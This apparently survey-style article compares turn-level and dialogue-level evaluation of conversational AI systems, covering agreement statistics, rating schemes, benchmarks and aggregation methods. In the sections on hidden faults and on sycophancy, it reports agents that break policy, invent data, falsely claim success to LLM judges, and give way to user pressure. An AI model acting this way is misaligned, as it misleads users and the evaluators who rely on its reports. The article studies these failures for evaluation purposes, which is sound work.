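# Turn-level and dialogue-level evaluation of conversational systems, and how to combine them

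## What are turn-level and dialogue-level evaluation?

A conversational system is a program that exchanges messages with a person in ordinary language, by text or voice. Examples include booking agents, voice assistants such as Amazon's Alexa, and chatbots built on large language models. To find out how well such a system works, its developers collect conversations and score them. There are two main ways to do this. Turn-level evaluation scores the system's replies one at a time, while dialogue-level evaluation gives the whole conversation a single score. The results can differ. For example, a booking agent may make a false statement halfway through and still book the right hotel, and a chatbot may give twenty sensible replies in a conversation that is tedious overall.

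### Turns, dialogues and systems

A turn is one user message and the system's reply to it, as in *Multi-domain Conversation Quality Evaluation via User Satisfaction Estimation* (Bodigutla, Polymenakos and Matsoukas, 2019), a study from Amazon. *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* (Deriu, Rodrigo and colleagues, 2019) instead calls each speaker's contribution a turn and a pair of them an exchange, so a conversation with five turns in one paper may have ten in another. A dialogue is the whole conversation between one user and one system.

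A turn-level score applies to one reply, judged in the context of the conversation before it, and a dialogue-level score applies to a whole dialogue. A system-level score pools the scores of many dialogues into one figure for the system, which can hide much of the disagreement between raters. *CIRCLED* (2026), which presents a dataset of dialogues about image search, compared human ratings with a language model's ratings of the same 50 dialogues, drawn from four sources. The rank correlation (1 means the same order, 0 no relation) was 0.65 across single dialogues and 1.00 across the averages of the four sources. The 1.00 means that the people and the model put the four averages in the same order, out of only 24 possible orders.

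Some evaluators use a unit between the turn and the dialogue, such as the user's request. *ToolTurns* (Gholami, King and Flanigan, 2026) had a simulated user make three requests per dialogue, and one request could take several turns if the system had to ask for a missing detail. The best system resolved 69.6% of the requests, but it resolved all three in only 39.8% of the dialogues.

### Systems with a task and systems without one

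A task-oriented system helps a user complete a defined task, such as booking a hotel. An open-domain system holds a conversation without a set task. Deriu and colleagues treat question-answering systems as a separate class. The type of system can determine whether a property such as dialogue length counts as a merit or a fault. Designers of task-oriented systems want short dialogues, while Deriu and colleagues describe longer ones as desirable in systems built for social conversation.

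A defined task also allows an outcome check, an automatic test of whether the system completed the task by the end of the dialogue. The evaluator writes down the user's goal as constraints, which describe what the user is looking for (a bar in the centre that serves beer), and requests, which list what the user wants to know about it (name, address, phone number). A program then compares the result with the goal. The standard measures for MultiWOZ and τ-bench, two widely used test sets, are outcome checks. Free conversation has no such goal, so evaluators have to rely on judgements of quality.

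Judgements of quality matter for task-oriented systems too. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-based Agents for Multi-Turn Conversations*, describe an agent that answers every question correctly but still fails overall because its replies are confusing or inconsistent. An outcome check also requires the evaluator to know the user's goal in advance, which is realistic in a test but much less so in live use. Gholami and colleagues found that task success and judged dialogue quality can rank models very differently.

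### Choices that do not depend on the level

*Unstructured Text Enhanced Open-domain Dialogue System* (2024), a survey, separates the form of a judgement from the thing judged. The form may be a Likert rating (a grade on a short ordered scale, usually 1 to 5), a yes/no label, or a pairwise comparison, in which the rater picks the better of two candidates. Each form can be used for single turns or whole dialogues. In *TD-Eval*, Acikgoz, Guo and colleagues (2025) rate single replies from 1 to 5 and compare whole dialogues in pairs, whereas Gholami and colleagues grade whole dialogues on a five-step scale. *IQ-Net* uses yes/no labels to mark single turns as defective or not.

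Who does the rating is a separate choice. A participant, an outside reader or an LLM judge (a large language model prompted to score or compare) can rate the conversation. Only the participants know how satisfied they were. But Ultes, Schmitt and Minker (2013), in *On Quality Ratings for Spoken Dialogue Systems*, point out that callers would have to rate each exchange by pressing a button or speaking, which disturbs the call and makes it longer. According to work that Deriu and colleagues review, users also interpret questionnaires differently and forget the task they were given in the laboratory. Outside readers avoid these problems but have to guess what the user felt.

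Studies often use different raters for turns and dialogues, which makes it hard to tell why the two sets of scores disagree. In *Joint Turn and Dialogue level User Satisfaction Estimation on Multi-Domain Conversations* (Bodigutla, Tiwari and colleagues, 2020), for example, experts scored the turns and the users scored the dialogues. A gap between the scores could come from the difference in raters as easily as from the difference in level.

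### Correlation and agreement

Evaluators use two kinds of statistic to compare raters with each other, or an automatic score with a human one. One is rank correlation, usually Spearman's $\rho$, which measures how closely two sets of scores match in the order they give the items. It runs from −1 (opposite order) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (same order). It ignores the scores' absolute values, so if one rater always scores a point lower than the other, $\rho$ is 1 even though they never give the same score.

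Agreement measures whether raters give the same label to the same item. The plain percentage is misleading when one label is very common, since two people who marked everything "good" without reading it would agree every time. Chance-corrected coefficients therefore subtract the agreement expected by luck:

$$\text{coefficient} = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed share of agreement and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance, so a value of 1 means full agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Cohen's kappa, a common version, computes $p_e$ from how often each rater uses each label. Krippendorff's alpha uses disagreement instead, $\alpha = 1 - D_o/D_e$, where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected if someone shuffled the labels among the items. Alpha works with many raters and missing ratings, and on an ordered scale it can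 treat ratings of 4 and 5 as a smaller disagreement than ratings of 1 and 5.

Gwet's AC1 keeps the general formula and changes the estimate of chance:

$$p_e = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k(1-\pi_k)$$

$K$ is the number of labels, and $\pi_k$ is the average share of ratings that fall on label $k$. With two labels, the expression never exceeds 0.5, and it shrinks as the ratings concentrate on one label.

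Suppose two raters mark 100 replies as good or bad. They agree that 90 are good and 2 are bad, and they disagree on the other 8, with each rater calling 4 of them bad. Raw agreement is 92%. Kappa is 0.29 because its formula estimates chance agreement at 89%, and alpha is also 0.29. AC1 is 0.91 because its formula estimates chance agreement at 11%.

Dialogue ratings tend to be lopsided in this way. Nearly 90% of the human ratings that Acikgoz and colleagues collected were 4 or 5, which is why they reported AC1. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* recommends AC1 or a similar measure once one outcome makes up more than about 60% of cases. The effect also appears in real data from other fields. In *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability*, four pairs of raters agreed on 88% to 100% of their diagnoses of one personality disorder. The lowest kappa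 among the pairs was 0.565, and the lowest AC1 was 0.757.

AC1 has its own weaknesses. It treats labels as unordered, so on a 1-to-5 scale it counts a one-point difference as a full disagreement (a related coefficient, AC2, handles ordered scales). *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* also warns against judging AC1 by the usual benchmarks for kappa. And AC1 can be high even when raters agree poorly on the rare bad cases. In the invented example, 10 replies were called bad by at least one rater, but only 2 of those by both. Someone looking for faulty replies might reasonably find the kappa of 0.29 more informative than the AC1 of 0.91.

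### What a "turn-level" score can mean

In the simplest turn-level evaluation, a rater judges one reply given the conversation before it. Acikgoz and colleagues give their LLM judge the user's message, the conversation so far, the result of the database search and the reply, but not what the user says next. Li, Wu and colleagues (2021) note in *How to Evaluate Your Dialogue Models* that earlier evaluations commonly fed the system a recorded conversation at each turn instead of its own previous replies. The system's early mistakes then don't carry over to later turns, so the scores don't show how it would perform in a live dialogue.

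Raters also score Interaction Quality turn by turn, but each score covers the whole interaction so far. Researchers at Ulm University developed the measure for telephone systems. *Analysis of Temporal Features for Interaction Quality Estimation* (Ultes, Schmitt and Minker, 2016) describes the procedure on 200 calls to a bus information line in Pittsburgh. Three trained students listened to each recording, put themselves in the caller's place, and rated every exchange from 1 to 5, considering only the call up to that point. The median of the three ratings became the label. Every call starts at 5, on the assumption that nothing has gone wrong yet.

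The original guidelines also limited how far the score could move at each step. *Actionable Conversational Quality Indicators for Improving Task-Oriented Dialog Systems* (2021) reports that 99.7% of the changes were 0, +1 or −1. Its annotators dropped the limits because people react to bad behaviour more sharply than the limits allowed. Under the original rules, a terrible reply after a good start can hardly score below 4, and a perfect reply late in a very bad call still scores low.

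Ultes and colleagues compared expert ratings with users' own, using data from a laboratory study in which 38 people made 128 calls to the bus system and rated each exchange as they went. Experts later rated the same 2,897 exchanges for Interaction Quality. The two sets of ratings had a rank correlation of 0.66 and a kappa of 0.5. Ultes and colleagues recommend expert ratings as a general substitute for user ratings because of this agreement and the lower cost. The relation is clearly real, but it is weak enough that an expert could easily misjudge a particular moment, and the rule that every call begins at 5 probably raises the correlation somewhat. The correlation is also between two running scores, so it does not show how well experts would predict a user's verdict on a finished dialogue.

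Amazon's researchers replaced Interaction Quality with a scheme called Response Quality. The rater scores each reply on its own merits, without tracking the state of the conversation, but can see the full conversation and must use the user's next message as evidence. A user who rephrases the request or sounds annoyed has probably received a poor reply.

| Score | Interaction Quality: the interaction so far | Response Quality: this reply |
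|---|---|---|
| 5 | Satisfactory | Excellent: meets the request fully and efficiently |
| 4 | Slightly unsatisfactory | Good: meets the request, but with surplus information or extra turns |
| 3 | Unsatisfactory | OK: meets it in part, or explains how the user can get it met |
| 2 | Very unsatisfactory | Bad: understands the request but does nothing to meet it |
| 1 | Extremely unsatisfactory | Terrible: neither understands nor meets the request |

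Bodigutla and colleagues gave several reasons for the change. Keeping a running account of the dialogue tires the rater. Because each Interaction Quality score depends on the ones before it, a low score does not show which turn was at fault. Alexa users also switch between music, calendar and weather in one session, so there may be no single interaction for a rater to follow.

They tested both schemes with eight users, who pursued 30 set goals and rated their own turns, by the latest response for half of the goals and by the interaction so far for the rest. Three annotators then applied each scheme. Between Response Quality annotators the rank correlation was 0.94, and their average scores correlated at 0.76 with the users' ratings. For Interaction Quality the figures were 0.20 and 0.32. (An earlier paper on the same study, Bodigutla, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Domain-Independent turn-level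 Dialogue Quality Evaluation via User Satisfaction Estimation*, has 0.26 and 0.36.)

This large gap does not show that Interaction Quality is unreliable everywhere. Deriu and colleagues report a correlation of 0.72 between expert raters on the Pittsburgh bus calls, where each caller wanted one thing. The Amazon annotators also had to mark where one interaction ended and the next began, and their kappa on that task was only 0.16. Raters who disagree about what "the interaction so far" includes are unlikely to agree on its quality. The bus figures are probably the better guide for a hotel booking with a single goal.

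### Two invented hotel bookings

Two made-up dialogues, P and Q, show how these choices affect a score. Each has five turns and a user who wants a room for two nights. The rater sees the conversation up to the reply, along with the hotel's database and terms, and rates the reply from 1 to 5.

| Turn | Dialogue P | Score | Dialogue Q | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Asks for the dates and the budget | 5 | Asks for the dates and the budget | 5 |
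| 2 | Offers two suitable hotels | 5 | Offers the same hotels in one overlong sentence | 4 |
| 3 | Describes the room the user picks | 5 | Describes it correctly, giving the price twice | 4 |
| 4 | Promises free cancellation, which the hotel does not offer | 1 | States the real terms, stiffly | 4 |
| 5 | Books the right room and confirms | 5 | Books the right room and repeats every detail | 4 |

An outcome check that covers only the booking passes both dialogues. Turn 4 of P gets a 1 only if the rater knows the hotel's terms. A Response Quality rater with only the recording would hear a contented user book the room, and might well give the false promise a 5. An Interaction Quality rater who takes the caller's point of view has no reason to lower the score either. Even one who knew the terms would probably lower it only to 4 under the original guidelines.

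## What does each level of evaluation miss?

The main weakness of dialogue-level scores is that a conversation can end well despite a serious fault in the middle, such as the false promise in dialogue P. Acikgoz and colleagues give a similar example, in which a system invents a restaurant. Outcome checks are the most likely to miss such faults, but even a person or LLM judge who noticed the promise would have to decide how much one bad reply in five should lower the score.

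### Faults that dialogue-level scores hide

Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, measured how often successful dialogues contain such faults. They used τ-bench, in which agents serve simulated customers of an airline and an online shop, and had an LLM judge read every transcript alongside the company's policy. The judge looked for six kinds of violation, including breaking the policy, misstating it and giving the customer invented data. Depending on the model and the business, 27% to 78% of the dialogues that τ-bench counts as successes contained at least one violation. Counting those dialogues as failures changed the ranking of the models. In the shop, Mistral-Large-3's success rate fell from 68% to 16%, while Kimi-K2-Thinking's fell from 61% to 27%.

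Cao and colleagues checked all 131 flagged airline successes by hand and confirmed about 94% of them. This check can only reveal false alarms, so the judge may also have missed violations. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) reports a similar result for τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, where agents broke at least one procedural rule in 48 of 58 dialogues with a perfect score. These rules cover steps such as asking for confirmation or using a required tool, so some violations probably did the customer no harm.

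The opposite error can occur when an agent fails but announces success. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) reports that confident wording systematically misleads LLM judges. An outcome check avoids this problem because it does not rely on the agent's claims.

Outcome checks also treat small and large failures alike. An agent that books the right hotel for the wrong night scores zero, the same as one that does nothing after the greeting. Cao and colleagues point out that a successful task that took 20 turns also counts the same as one that took three. (Their own stricter measure has a similar weakness, because any violation, however minor, turns a success into a failure.) These problems come more from yes/no scoring than from the level of evaluation. In one ToolTurns problem, the user wanted to know when the Lakers would play. One agent found a date but admitted that it could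 not confirm the time, and another made up three dates. The judge failed both on that single request. A rating from 1 to 5 can show more degrees of success or failure at either level.

A dialogue-level score also doesn't show where the fault lies. If a rater gave P a 2, the developer would still have to read five turns to find the false promise, and real conversations can be much longer. Improvements are just as hard to see. Gholami and colleagues tested a program that corrects their simulated user's messages. On the 536 messages it rewrote, a rule-based count of defects fell by 41%, and blinded annotators preferred the new version in 76 of 120 pairs. But when an LLM judge scored the simulated user over whole dialogues, the average rose only from 0.862 to 0.871. The program left more than half of the messages unchanged, and an overall score averages the rewritten ones with the rest. The experiment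 concerned the user's side of the conversation, but fixing a few of a system's replies would presumably have a similarly small effect on its dialogue-level score.

### Replies that look different on their own

Turn-level scores would find P's false promise at once, but they have trouble with faults that the conversation later repairs. *Toward More Accurate and Generalizable Evaluation Metrics for Task-Oriented Dialogs* (Komma, Chandrasekarasastry and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a made-up conversation with a voice assistant. The user asks for the score of "the giants game" and hears about the New York Giants, a football team. The user says they meant the San Francisco baseball team, which they think is playing the Cubs. The assistant answers that the team lost the night before and will play the Cubs that evening at seven.

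A turn-level rater would mark down the first reply because it fails to give the user what they wanted. But one short correction fixed the problem, and the second reply also cleared up the user's mistaken belief that a game was under way. Komma and colleagues consider the dialogue good, since people often misunderstand and correct each other in conversations that still succeed.

The same paper, from researchers working on Alexa, has some evidence on how often turn scores cause good dialogues to be rated as poor. It used an automatic model to estimate the probability that each turn was defective, averaged these scores over each dialogue, and flagged the dialogue if the average reached 0.5. On 714 dialogues with expert ratings, 84% of the flagged dialogues were poor, but the method missed 46% of the poor ones, so wrongly flagging good dialogues was the smaller problem. It was the larger problem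 on 105 dialogues from a shopping service, where the method found 77% of the poor dialogues but only 39% of those it flagged were poor. The result clearly depends on the service, and it would also change with the threshold.

Turn-level scores can also be too generous, because some faults appear only when replies are compared with each other. *SKG-Eval* (Shil and Samui, 2026) lists contradiction, changed values, topic drift and silently forgotten constraints. *ACUTE-EVAL* adds repetition. In each of the invented hotel examples below, the later reply could seem acceptable on its own.

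| Fault | Example |
|---|---|
| Contradiction | The agent says that the pool is open all year, and later that it closes in winter |
| Changed value | The room costs €120 at turn 2 and €140 at turn 4, with no explanation |
| Lost constraint | The user asks for a room without stairs, and three turns later the agent offers one on the second floor with no lift |
| Topic drift | The user asks about parking, and the replies move on to car hire and then to scenic drives |
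| Repetition | The agent recommends the hotel restaurant in every reply |

These faults can be subtle. *RankJudge* (2026), which generates conversations for testing LLM judges, includes contradictions that change only a qualifier and plausible answers that violate an early instruction. Repetition is easier to notice, but *ACUTE-EVAL* (2019) points out that comparing two systems on single replies cannot reveal it, even though people are known to dislike it.

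### Missing context and missing categories

A rater may miss a fault that spans several turns because they haven't seen the earlier turns, or because their rubric has no place to record it. Showing the rater more of the conversation can help in the first case, but the second requires changing the rubric.

In *Context Does Matter*, Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke (2024) tested how missing context affects ratings. Crowd workers rated replies from 40 conversations about film recommendations, with three workers per reply. Different workers saw none, some or all of the earlier messages. Without context, workers judged more replies to be relevant, probably because they had no evidence against them. A horror film recommendation looks fine to someone who has not read that the user hates horror. Workers also agreed more about relevance when they had more context, with Cohen's kappa rising from 0.53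 with none to 0.61 with some and 0.70 with all of it.

More context did not help with every question. Workers in the same study rated how useful each reply was after seeing the user's next message too. Their agreement was 0.64 with no earlier context, 0.68 with some and 0.56 with all of it. Siro and colleagues suggest that the full conversation made usefulness more ambiguous. With only 40 replies, these differences could also be partly due to chance.

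Missing context can also cause a judge to report errors that did not occur. In ToolTurns, the judge of task success receives only the part of the dialogue that belongs to the current request. In one dialogue, an agent looked up the contents of a user's cryptocurrency wallet and reported them correctly. When the user then asked for a breakdown, a second lookup returned an empty list, and the agent repeated the earlier figures. The judge had not received the first lookup, so it wrongly labeled the figures as fabricated. The agent can still be faulted for ignoring the conflict between the two lookups.

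The second cause is a rubric without the right category. In *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026), a study of a food-ordering agent, the LLM judge described faults in the cart or the confirmation step in 114 conversations but filed 113 of them under "brand voice".

### Which qualities researchers rate at each level

Researchers who design a rubric must decide which qualities to rate in a reply and which to rate in a whole conversation. *Unsupervised Evaluation of Interactive Dialog with DialoGPT* (Mehri and Eskenazi, 2020) makes this choice explicit in its FED dataset, which contains 124 open-domain conversations: 40 between a person and Google's chatbot Meena, 44 with an older chatbot, Mitsuku, and 40 between two people, one of whom played the part of the system. Five crowd workers rated each conversation without knowing which system was involved. They rated three replies in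 context, then the whole dialogue.

| | Each reply | The whole dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Qualities rated | Interesting, engaging, specific, relevant, correct, semantically appropriate, understandable, fluent | Coherent, able to recover from errors, consistent, diverse, deep on its topics, likeable, understanding of the user, flexible, informative, inquisitive |
| Overall impression of Mitsuku (1–5) | 3.81 | 3.10 |
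| Overall impression of Meena | 4.19 | 4.11 |
| Overall impression of the human | 3.85 | 4.60 |

Most of the faults in the hotel table are covered only by the dialogue-level questions in the right-hand column. The workers saw the context of each reply, but no turn-level question was about whether the reply agreed with earlier ones or repeated them. The "Correct" question, about whether the system had misunderstood the conversation, might cover some of these cases. The Giants dialogue would probably lose points for correctness at turn 1 and earn some for error recovery over the whole conversation.

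Meena's replies scored higher than the human ones on overall impression, but the human conversations scored half a point higher than Meena's. The same workers rated both levels, so a difference in raters cannot explain the reversal, although it could in the Amazon study of user satisfaction. The choice of qualities cannot directly explain it either, because the workers gave an overall impression at each level. On the detailed dialogue questions, Meena fell furthest behind in topic depth and diversity, which build up over many turns. Perhaps people write plain messages that still develop the conversation. However, the workers rated only three replies per conversation, so the remaining replies may account for part of the gap.

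### Separating the effect of the conversation from the difficulty of the request

When a reply late in a conversation is poor, the earlier turns may have confused the model, or the request may have been hard. *TURNWISE* (Graf, Pyatkin et al., 2026) presents a test to distinguish these causes. It takes requests from AlpacaEval, an existing set of single prompts, and places each one at the end of a conversation of up to eight user messages on related topics. Every user message makes sense by itself, so a model can answer the last one without the others. GPT-4 wrote the earlier assistant replies, so all models continue from the same conversations.

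An LLM judge then compared the model's final reply with GPT-4's reply to the same request asked alone (the Absolute setting) and with the model's own reply to the request asked alone (the Self setting). A Self score of 50% means the earlier conversation made no difference on average, and a lower score means it made the replies worse.

| Model | AlpacaEval: request alone, against GPT-4 (%) | Absolute: after a conversation, against GPT-4 (%) | Self: after a conversation, against its own reply (%) |
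|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 42.2 | 36.8 | 38.9 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 60.1 | 52.4 | 34.0 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 49.7 | 48.9 | 53.2 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 69.6 | 67.7 | 48.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.3 | 18.7 | 40.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 27.7 | 26.3 | 36.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 83.4 | 82.5 | 42.0 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 68.0 | 68.2 | 41.1 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 88.5 | 83.5 | 40.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 83.5 | 82.1 | 47.6 |

By the Self measure, nine of the ten models did worse after a conversation than on single requests. GPT-5 Chat and Llama 3.1 8B have the same Self score, although they are the best and worst in the table at single requests. Performance on single requests is evidently a poor predictor of how well a model copes with a conversation.

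The size of the effect is less certain. Seven of the models changed by less than 2.5 points between AlpacaEval and the Absolute setting, which looks much milder than the Self scores. One possible reason is that LLM judges tend to favour longer replies, and the Self measure, unlike the other two, does not correct for length. A model could score lower on it just because its replies get shorter once a conversation is under way.

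Training seems to matter. When Graf and colleagues fine-tuned an early version of Olmo 3 7B on 10,000 artificial multi-turn conversations, its Self score rose from 30.1% to 42.9%. But the test scores only the last reply, which never depends on what came before, so a model could do well and still forget constraints or contradict itself. Because GPT-4 wrote the earlier replies, the test also doesn't measure how a model handles its own mistakes.

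### When quality and completion disagree

In ToolTurns, each agent continues from its own replies. Gholami and colleagues scored task success separately from dialogue quality, which they scored with a rubric of five aspects: correctness (30% of the total), consistency, relevance and efficiency (20% each), and adaptability (10%). Across nine agents, the rank correlation between rubric score and task success was only 0.23. GPT-5.4-mini came first on the rubric and second to last on task success, while GLM-5.2 came seventh on the rubric and second on task success.

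The rubric and the success test disagree mainly because they reward different things. The judge applied the rubric to whole dialogues and the success test to single requests, but this difference in level explains very little of the disagreement. Success can also be counted by dialogue, by asking whether the agent resolved all three requests, and the resulting ranking correlates at 0.97 with the ranking by single requests. Its correlation with the rubric, calculated from the published scores, is 0.32, compared with 0.23 for the ranking by single requests. With nine agents, neither 0.23 nor 0.32 can be distinguished from zero.

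In one problem, a user asked about the features of the Samsung Galaxy S23, but the phone database returned a list of brands that stopped at Lenovo. GPT-5.4-mini said that it could not find Samsung and gave up on this request and both follow-ups. It resolved none of the three requests but scored 0.925 on the rubric. Claude Opus 4.8 told the user that the database was unreliable and described the phone from its own knowledge. It resolved all three requests and scored 0.60. GPT-5.4-mini never contradicted its tools and made few unnecessary calls, which is most of what the rubric measures. Whether an agent should answer from memory when its tools fail is debatable, but a developer who looked only at the rubric would not learn that GPT-5.4-mini had failed all of the user's requests. In 63 dialogues, GPT-5.4-mini scored at least 0.9 on the rubric while failing every request.

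### Giving way under pressure

Some properties exist only in the order of the replies, such as how long a model resists a user who keeps pushing a false or harmful view. *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (Hong, Byun and colleagues, 2025) introduces SYCON-Bench, a benchmark that measures this. Sycophancy here means conforming to the user's beliefs whether or not they are right. The benchmark has 500 conversations of five turns each. In 100, the model has to defend a position in a debate. In 200, the user's question assumes a stereotype, and in the other 200 it rests on a false premise. The user's follow-up messages apply pressure according to a fixed plan.

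GPT-4o labels each reply according to whether the model held the expected position. Two measures summarise the labels. Turn of Flip records when the model first gives way, and Number of Flip counts how often it changes sides. (The published averages for Turn of Flip go as low as 0.72, so the count evidently starts at zero and amounts to the number of replies before the model gives way.) Three invented sequences show why an average of the labels would not be enough:

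| Replies 1 to 5 | Share of replies that hold | Turn of Flip | Number of Flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| holds, holds, holds, yields, yields | 60% | 3 | 1 |
| yields, yields, holds, holds, holds | 60% | 0 | 1 |
| holds, yields, holds, yields, holds | 60% | 1 | 4 |

The first model's position weakens over the dialogue, the second's recovers, and the third's never stabilizes. The turn-level labels record these patterns, but averaging the labels removes them.

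Across the 17 models tested, resistance varied greatly with the type of pressure. GPT-4o kept its position for an average of 4.67 replies in debates, but only 1.23 when the question assumed a stereotype. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model, kept its position for an average of 0.83 replies in debates and changed sides 2.63 times per conversation.

Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) object in *FIGS* that SYCON-Bench does not distinguish giving way from changing one's mind for a good reason. In their main example, a team lead claims that a colleague missed a deadline on purpose. A model has given way if it starts to agree because the user says "I need you to take my side", but has behaved correctly if it does so because the user produces a message in which the colleague admits it. A label that records only the change of position would treat the two cases alike. The objection is weaker for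 the SYCON-Bench debates, where the user repeats the same disagreement without offering any argument.

FIGS instead uses a simulated user that reacts to what the model says, and an LLM judge that reads the full transcript and scores the whole conversation from 1 to 4 for sycophancy. The judge can therefore consider whether new evidence justified a change, but the score doesn't show when the change happened. FIGS conversations are also short. Pulipaka and colleagues describe them as ten turns long, but they count each message as a turn, so the model replies only five times. Neither benchmark would detect a model that first gives way at its twelfth reply. *SPINE* (2026) applies pressure for up to 25 turns, with each challenge written in response to the model's last reply, though Pulipaka and colleagues consider such near-constant cross-examination unlike ordinary conversation.

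## How should turn scores be turned into a dialogue score?

The two hotel dialogues have the same average turn score, 4.2, although most people would probably prefer Q's stiff agent to P's, which promised free cancellation. An aggregation rule combines a dialogue's turn scores into one dialogue-level score. The usual rule is to take the average. Other rules give more weight to the worst reply or the latest ones, and can rank either P or Q higher. If the aim is to predict how a user would judge the whole conversation, the rule should combine turns roughly as people do.

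### How people combine their impressions

Order affects overall judgements in at least two ways. Early information shapes a judgement more than later information under the primacy effect, and less under the recency effect. *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* (2022) summarises the psychological research on these effects. Recency is stronger when people judge immediately, while the latest information is fresh. The two effects can also occur together, in which case the middle counts least. In the paper's own data, later turns weighed more.

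The peak-end rule holds that people judge an experience largely by its most intense moment and by how it ended. *Does network quality matter?* (2018), a field study of mobile phone users, treats the worst moment as the peak and notes that such effects apply less when people judge the experience long afterwards. Recency and the peak-end rule are therefore both likely to apply when users rate a chatbot as soon as the conversation ends.

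Research on web search supports giving later turns more weight. A search session resembles a dialogue because the user makes several queries, each with its own score. According to *Session-level Normalization and Click-through Data Enhancement for Session-based Evaluation* (2024), user studies have found a recency effect in satisfaction with whole sessions. In an earlier comparison of session measures, those that account for recency correlated most strongly with users' satisfaction.

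In an earlier study of task-oriented dialogues, *Understanding User Satisfaction with Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (2022), Siro and colleagues similarly found that a successful suggestion in the final turn influenced the overall impression more than the turns before it. Even a rater with perfect recall might give the last turns more weight, because they usually determine whether the user gets what they came for, so the effect may not be due to memory. People also forgave many poor replies, as 43% of the turns with an irrelevant reply came from dialogues that left a satisfactory impression overall.

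*Towards Better Understanding of User Satisfaction in Open-Domain Conversational Search* (Chu, Ai and colleagues, 2022) suggests the opposite. The study collected 1,131 dialogues in Chinese between 51 users, who asked their own questions, and 25 people who played the system and looked up answers with ordinary search engines. After each dialogue, the user rated every reply from 0 to 4 and then the whole conversation. Outside annotators also rated the replies and conversations.

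Chu and colleagues then tested how well turn ratings predict a user's preference. They took two dialogues by the same user, one satisfactory and one not, and checked whether the aggregated turn ratings could identify the satisfactory one. Random guessing would be right half the time.

| Source of the turn ratings | All turns weighted equally (%) | Weights depend on position (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The users themselves | 86.6 | 87.8 |
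| Outside annotators | 66.5 | 68.0 |

The weighting formula worked best when it favoured early turns rather than middle or late ones. The gain was only one or two points, though, and was not statistically significant for the outside annotators' ratings. The dialogues also averaged only about three replies, which makes early and late turns hard to distinguish. Perhaps the first answer matters more in search because it often deals with the main question, whereas a booking agent's most important reply tends to come at the end.

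The results do not fit the peak-end rule well either. Chu and colleagues let the weights depend on the ratings and found that high ratings should get more weight than low ones. They suspect that the outside annotators' low ratings were less trustworthy, because people differ in how much a poor reply annoys them. Together, the studies give some reason to weight late turns more heavily in task-oriented dialogues, but they do not support using the same weights everywhere.

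### How much of an overall rating the average captures

In the table above, who rated the turns mattered far more than how the formula weighted them. Part of the users' advantage may come from the procedure, because they rated the whole dialogue just after rating its turns and could keep the two consistent. But outside annotators also did poorly when they rated the dialogue directly, picking the right dialogue in 64.6% of pairs, and in 69.0% after several rounds of revision and discussion. Averaging their turn ratings worked about as well (66.5%), so in this study aggregation lost little of what the annotators knew.

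*What is wrong with you?* (Ghazarian, Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2022) compared average turn scores with overall dialogue ratings in open-domain chat. Its dataset, ConTurE, has 119 written dialogues of about nine turns each. Three crowd workers rated each reply 0, 1 or 2 by how much they liked it, and the majority label became the turn score. Different crowd workers had already rated the whole dialogues for a research competition. The average turn score had a rank correlation of 0.48 with the overall rating. The Pearson correlation, which measures how close the relation is to a straight line, was 0.45.

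The match was weaker for most individual qualities, with a rank correlation of 0.40 for consistency, 0.35 for topic depth and 0.25 for diversity. The low correlation for diversity makes sense, since a reply can be likeable on its own and still repeat the content of the previous three.

Some of the gap between 0.48 and 1 must come from noise in the ratings. The workers who labelled the turns had a Krippendorff's alpha of only 0.31, and a noisy score cannot correlate perfectly with anything. A standard formula describes the effect:

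$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{R_{\text{turns}} \times R_{\text{dialogue}}}$$

Here $R_{\text{turns}}$ is the reliability of the averaged turn scores and $R_{\text{dialogue}}$ is that of the dialogue ratings, where reliability is the share of the variation in a score that is not noise. The alpha of 0.31 cannot be used directly as $R_{\text{turns}}$ because it describes single labels, and errors partly cancel when three workers vote on each turn and the results for nine turns are averaged. The true correlation would be 0.60 if both reliabilities were 0.8, and 0.80 if both were 0.6. On these assumptions, noise accounts for between a quarter and three fifths of the gap, and the rest is a real difference between liking the replies and liking the conversation.

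A second dataset in the same paper, of spoken conversations between Alexa users and a social chatbot, supports this reading. An experienced annotator read each transcript, marked every reply as appropriate or not, and rated the whole conversation from 1 to 5. The rank correlation between these labels and the overall ratings was only 0.46 (0.50 by Pearson's measure). Differences between raters cannot explain the weak correlation, because the same person gave both judgments. The yes/no labels may explain some of it, since an awkward reply and a disastrous one get the same label.

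The annotators' turn labels hardly predicted the users' own ratings, with a rank correlation of 0.12. A program that estimated the users' sentiment from their words and tone of voice did better, with a correlation of 0.37 when its estimates were averaged over the conversation. Ghazarian and colleagues point out that the annotators read only transcripts and could go back over them, while users heard each reply once and may have forgotten the early ones.

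### PARADISE: learning the weights from users

An evaluator can use users' ratings to estimate how much each part of a dialogue matters, instead of guessing. *PARADISE* (Walker, Litman and colleagues, 1997) introduced this approach for telephone systems. It predicts satisfaction without turn scores, using a measure of task success and counts of things that make a dialogue more work for the user, such as its length or the number of utterances used to correct misunderstandings.

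To measure success, the evaluator lists the information that user and system have to exchange. For a train enquiry this might be the departure city, the arrival city, the part of the day and the exact departure time. Comparing the values at the end of the dialogue with the correct ones gives a kappa. The performance formula is

$$\text{performance} = \alpha\,z(\kappa) - \bigl(w_1 z(c_1) + \dots + w_n z(c_n)\bigr)$$

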